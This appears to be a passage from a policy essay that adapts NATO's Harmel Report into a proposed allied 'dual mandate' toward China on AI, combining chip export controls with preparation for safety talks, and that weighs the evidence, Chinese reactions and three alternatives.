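| NATO's approval of the Harmel study to the finished report | 12 | 10 times | 3 times |
| Dual-track decision to the opening of talks in Geneva | 24 | About 100 times | 10 times |
| Harmel Report to the Treaty of Moscow | 32 | About 470 times | About 22 times |

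A trend this steep may not last, so the larger figures are not forecasts. But even the growth in the first row would be a problem. If the coalition spent a year agreeing on a text, as NATO did, the longest tasks would grow from 27 hours to 270 in that time, or nearly seven working weeks.

The measurements are uncertain, but the uncertainty does not help the coalition much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's pace, the length of tasks models can complete would grow by that factor in a little over four months. METR may have used stronger people to time its harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test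 and that could still change the doubling time.

A proposal about the models of 2026 may be out of date before China replies to it, though a longer task is not necessarily more dangerous. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI's progress. The mandate would need a deadline like that of 1979, which forced NATO's governments to decide.

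Governments can act quickly on simple measures. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel four months after their May summit, partly because they left out the harder details. Their announcement did not say who would staff the channel.

### What can outsiders see?

NATO could manage without an agreed view of Soviet intentions partly because it could watch Soviet forces. Its experts argued with Moscow for years about the number of soldiers, but nobody could hide an armoured division for long. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but satellites cannot show what companies train inside them.

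The dispute over "distillation", the practice of training one AI model on the answers of another, shows the difficulty. In September the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the charges unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The best evidence would probably be in the records of the American companies whose models were allegedly copied. An ally with no leading AI company would have to decide whether to believe those companies.

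Better access does not always remove uncertainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside evaluators study how much AI was speeding up its own research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about it. Outsiders have much less chance of judging an unreleased model in a Chinese laboratory that has not given them access.

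China's open-weight models are easier to judge. Any member can download one and test it for dangerous abilities without Beijing's permission. Members can also record whether China answers an alert, or whether a Chinese buyer has diverted chips. They could therefore assess much of China's conduct without agreeing on its intentions, but they would miss the unreleased models, which matter most.

### Who controls the models?

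NATO's governments commanded the divisions they promised, but private companies own the leading AI models, and most coalition members host none of these companies.

Companies also control much of the information. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public material from METR's published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a coalition trying to agree on a proposal to China would also need the details, which a company has good commercial reasons to keep from foreign governments.

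Some companies also conduct a kind of foreign policy. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. He also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A Chinese official may not know whether such an essay reflects American policy, especially when Washington tightens chip controls two months later.

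Governments can still pass laws and refuse export licences, and the curbs on Fable and Mythos suggest that Washington can act quickly when it wants to. But if members promised restraint to China, they would be doing so on behalf of companies that had not agreed to it and over which most members have no legal power.

### The case for a mandate

The coalition could adopt a dual mandate without deciding whether Beijing takes catastrophic risk seriously, a question the evidence may never settle. Under the same policy, a government that distrusts China could support chip controls, and a more hopeful one could support safety talks. Each would also have an answer for critics at home.

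A mandate would also make it harder for Beijing or Washington to deal with members one at a time. A Dutch minister under pressure from Beijing could say that equipment controls were part of a joint policy that included an offer to talk. The minister could also ask why Washington had relaxed its own controls without consulting anyone.

AI also gives sceptics a reason for engagement that NATO's sceptics lacked. A hostile Soviet Union might have gained from tricking the West into disarming, but even a hostile China would gain nothing from losing control of its own AI, and a catastrophe that began there might spread. Some safety cooperation is therefore worth having even if Beijing is insincere about everything else. Suppose that in the worked example, when the other side is insincere, this adds one point to every policy that includes engagement. With *c* at 1, the least hopeful member willing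 to do both would then put the chance of sincerity at 25% rather than 40%. Members would still have to withhold any knowledge that helps someone build a weapon.

Preparation may be the most useful part of a dual mandate. NATO officials listed subjects for negotiation in 1969, before most of the talks had begun, and Gorbachev accepted a version of the zero option six years after Reagan proposed it. If an accident frightened Washington and Beijing into serious talks, they might have only weeks to agree on something. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Allied officials could work on both without waiting for China.

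Several contributors to the roundtable by Beckley and colleagues support pairing firmness with reassurance towards China. Shannon Vaughn warns that deterrence alone can deepen mistrust and wants reliable channels between the two militaries. Aaron Glasserman suggests reassuring Beijing in regions where interests clash less, such as the Middle East, to offset tension elsewhere. Coalition members could also offer reassurance within technology policy by being open about how to test AI models for dangerous behaviour while staying firm on chips.

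A dual mandate might also maintain public support. In the early 1980s, West Europeans accepted missiles more readily when they came with an offer to negotiate. Voters may likewise be more willing to accept controls that eliminate jobs in Eindhoven or Seoul if those controls come with such an offer. Catastrophic risk is also no longer an obscure worry. It had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

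### How might Beijing read it?

China's responses in November are the best evidence. On the 16th the US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips. The next day the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked it to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Xi met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI's security risks.

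Beijing was therefore willing to talk about AI safety while it was angry about chips. But neither government seems to have publicised the separate AI dialogue session they had promised for November, so the quarrel may have had some effect. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the strains on relations.

Beijing has also responded to a policy that openly combined talks with pressure. In October a reporter asked China's commerce ministry about a European Union plan to continue intensive trade consultations while adding restrictions. The ministry replied that Europe should not imagine it could benefit from applying pressure, and denied that pressure had produced a recent understanding on hybrid cars. But the ministry would have said this whether or not the pressure had worked, and China had reached the understanding while Europe was considering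 further restrictions.

A coalition might provoke more resistance than a single government would. In July the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China always rejects closed, exclusive small groups, according to *Chinesisches Außenministerium* (2026), a German-language report from China's state radio. He was talking about American spending against Chinese influence abroad, but in August he said much the same about AI. Asked about the State Department's draft letter, he said China did not want to form camps and each country had the right to choose its partners. The Soviet Union led its own alliance and was used to negotiating between blocs. China has no comparable bloc on AI, so it has more to gain by dealing with members separately and by telling developing countries that the Americans want to shut them out.

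Beijing could easily conclude that the coalition's real aim was to keep China behind, and that it was offering talks to make the restrictions look respectable. Some members would want to keep China behind, and the chip rules would keep reinforcing Beijing's suspicion. Moscow was also suspicious of NATO, but NATO was not preventing it from building tanks.

### The rest of the case against

NATO's ministers had at least named a goal, a peaceful order in Europe with a solution to the German question. The members of an AI coalition have no agreed equivalent. Washington wants to keep its lead, and if Salib is right, China will not sign anything that makes that lead permanent. A mandate to seek a settlement would obscure the question of whether the United States would ever accept equality.

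Members could also use the mandate selectively. A government that wanted to sell more machines to China could describe the sales as engagement, much as Europeans defended the Siberian pipeline as détente. Paragraph 7 would leave it free to do so.

The mandate could also produce many meetings and few results. NATO's force reduction talks lasted more than fifteen years without a treaty, and the allies could survive that. An AI coalition that spent even two years refining proposals might find that the systems it feared already existed. Its members might also have done less on their own, believing the coalition was handling the problem.

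These objections are strong enough to rule out copying the Harmel Report unchanged. The two most damaging, the lack of time and the absence of a council, are also the two that a better text could partly fix, but no text could make an unwilling American government consult.

### A draft for AI

The following draft is an illustration adapted from four paragraphs of the Harmel Report, and it is not any government's proposal.

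- **Two tasks (paragraph 5).** The members will protect themselves against the theft and hostile use of advanced AI, and will limit exports of the most capable chips for as long as they judge this necessary. They will also seek arrangements with China to prevent AI from causing mass death or escaping human control. They will not make emergency contacts depend on progress in other disputes.
- **Freedom and consultation (paragraph 7).** Each member decides its own policy. It will tell the others before it changes its chip controls or makes an offer to China on AI safety, early enough for them to object. No member loses its place by joining a body to which China belongs.
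- **Preparation (paragraph 12).** The members will keep proposals ready for the time when talks are possible. These will include a definition of a serious incident, rules for answering an alert, and methods of testing models.
- **Reciprocal limits (paragraph 13).** The members will study limits that both sides could accept and check, such as a pause before releasing a model that has failed an agreed safety test. They will offer China nothing that they would refuse to apply to their own companies.

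The Harmel Report had no review dates. For AI, officials should revise the proposals every six months. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would roughly triple in that time. The mandate itself should continue unless members agree to end it. If it expired automatically, any unhappy government could block its renewal. NATO's doctrine lasted partly because nobody had to renew it.

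The text would also need agreed tests of conduct, which NATO avoided. Members would find it easier to agree on the consequences before an incident than during one:

| Chinese conduct | How members could observe it | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Officials answer an alert promptly and send warnings of their own | Records of the channel, if Washington shares them | Exchange fuller incident reports |
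| A company publishes safety tests with an open-weight model | Members' institutes download the model and repeat the tests | Share more testing methods |
| The government holds back a strong model after a failed test | Official notice, confirmed by visiting experts | Offer talks on reciprocal limits |
| A buyer diverts restricted chips | Customs and licensing records | Cut off that buyer, but keep safety contacts open |

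Passing the third test would be the best evidence of sincerity, but it would be hard to confirm, because Beijing could announce a delay and keep using the model in secret. The coalition should keep the alert channel open whatever the tests show, since members would need it most when relations were worst.

Two further additions would address problems that NATO did not have. First, companies would have to report serious incidents and dangerous test results to their own governments, which could then share a summary with other members. Second, Washington would have to brief the coalition before and after each session of its dialogue with Beijing. The Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting this obligation, so the allies would probably have to bargain for it.

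### Three alternatives

The United States and China could keep talking without involving other governments. Their companies build most of the strongest models, so an agreement between them would cover much of the danger, and two governments can move faster than twenty-five. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, and allied officials would add little to an urgent telephone call. But the dialogue depends heavily on two leaders, and if either lost interest, nobody else would have the proposals or contacts to continue it.

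Governments could instead bring China into a forum from the start, as Britain did at Bletchley and hopes to do again through the G20. China could not then accuse the members of forming a bloc against it. The United States is more likely to be an obstacle, because it opposes global AI rules. With Chinese officials in the room, the other members also could not discuss how to protect themselves from Chinese cyberattacks. The Helsinki conference worked for the West partly because NATO's members had spent years preparing for it among themselves, so governments would still have some need for a smaller group alongside a wider forum.

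The coalition could instead compete without a standing offer. This is the best policy for a member that thinks its own side can develop AI quickly and safely and is nearly certain that Beijing is insincere. It also avoids sending China mixed signals. But it leaves the coalition with no proposals ready after an accident, and it gives hopeful members a reason to make private arrangements with Beijing.

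| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China talks alone | Speed | Allies may learn of concessions too late | The interest of two leaders |
| A forum with China from the start | Harder for Beijing to reject | Members cannot plan their defences there | American consent |
| Competition without an offer | Clear, and needs no agreement with China | No proposals ready in a crisis | A lead that lasts and is safe |
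| A standing dual mandate | Keeps different members together and prepares proposals | Slow, and Beijing may see it as a camp | Regular American consultation |

Bilateral talks are the best of these options for emergency measures, because only Washington and Beijing can make the alert channel work. A mandate would be more useful for supporting those talks than for replacing them. It could start small, with officials from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Britain agreeing this winter on what counts as a serious AI incident and giving the definition to the Americans before their next session with China. They would not need a treaty or Beijing's consent, and they would soon learn whether Washington was willing to listen.
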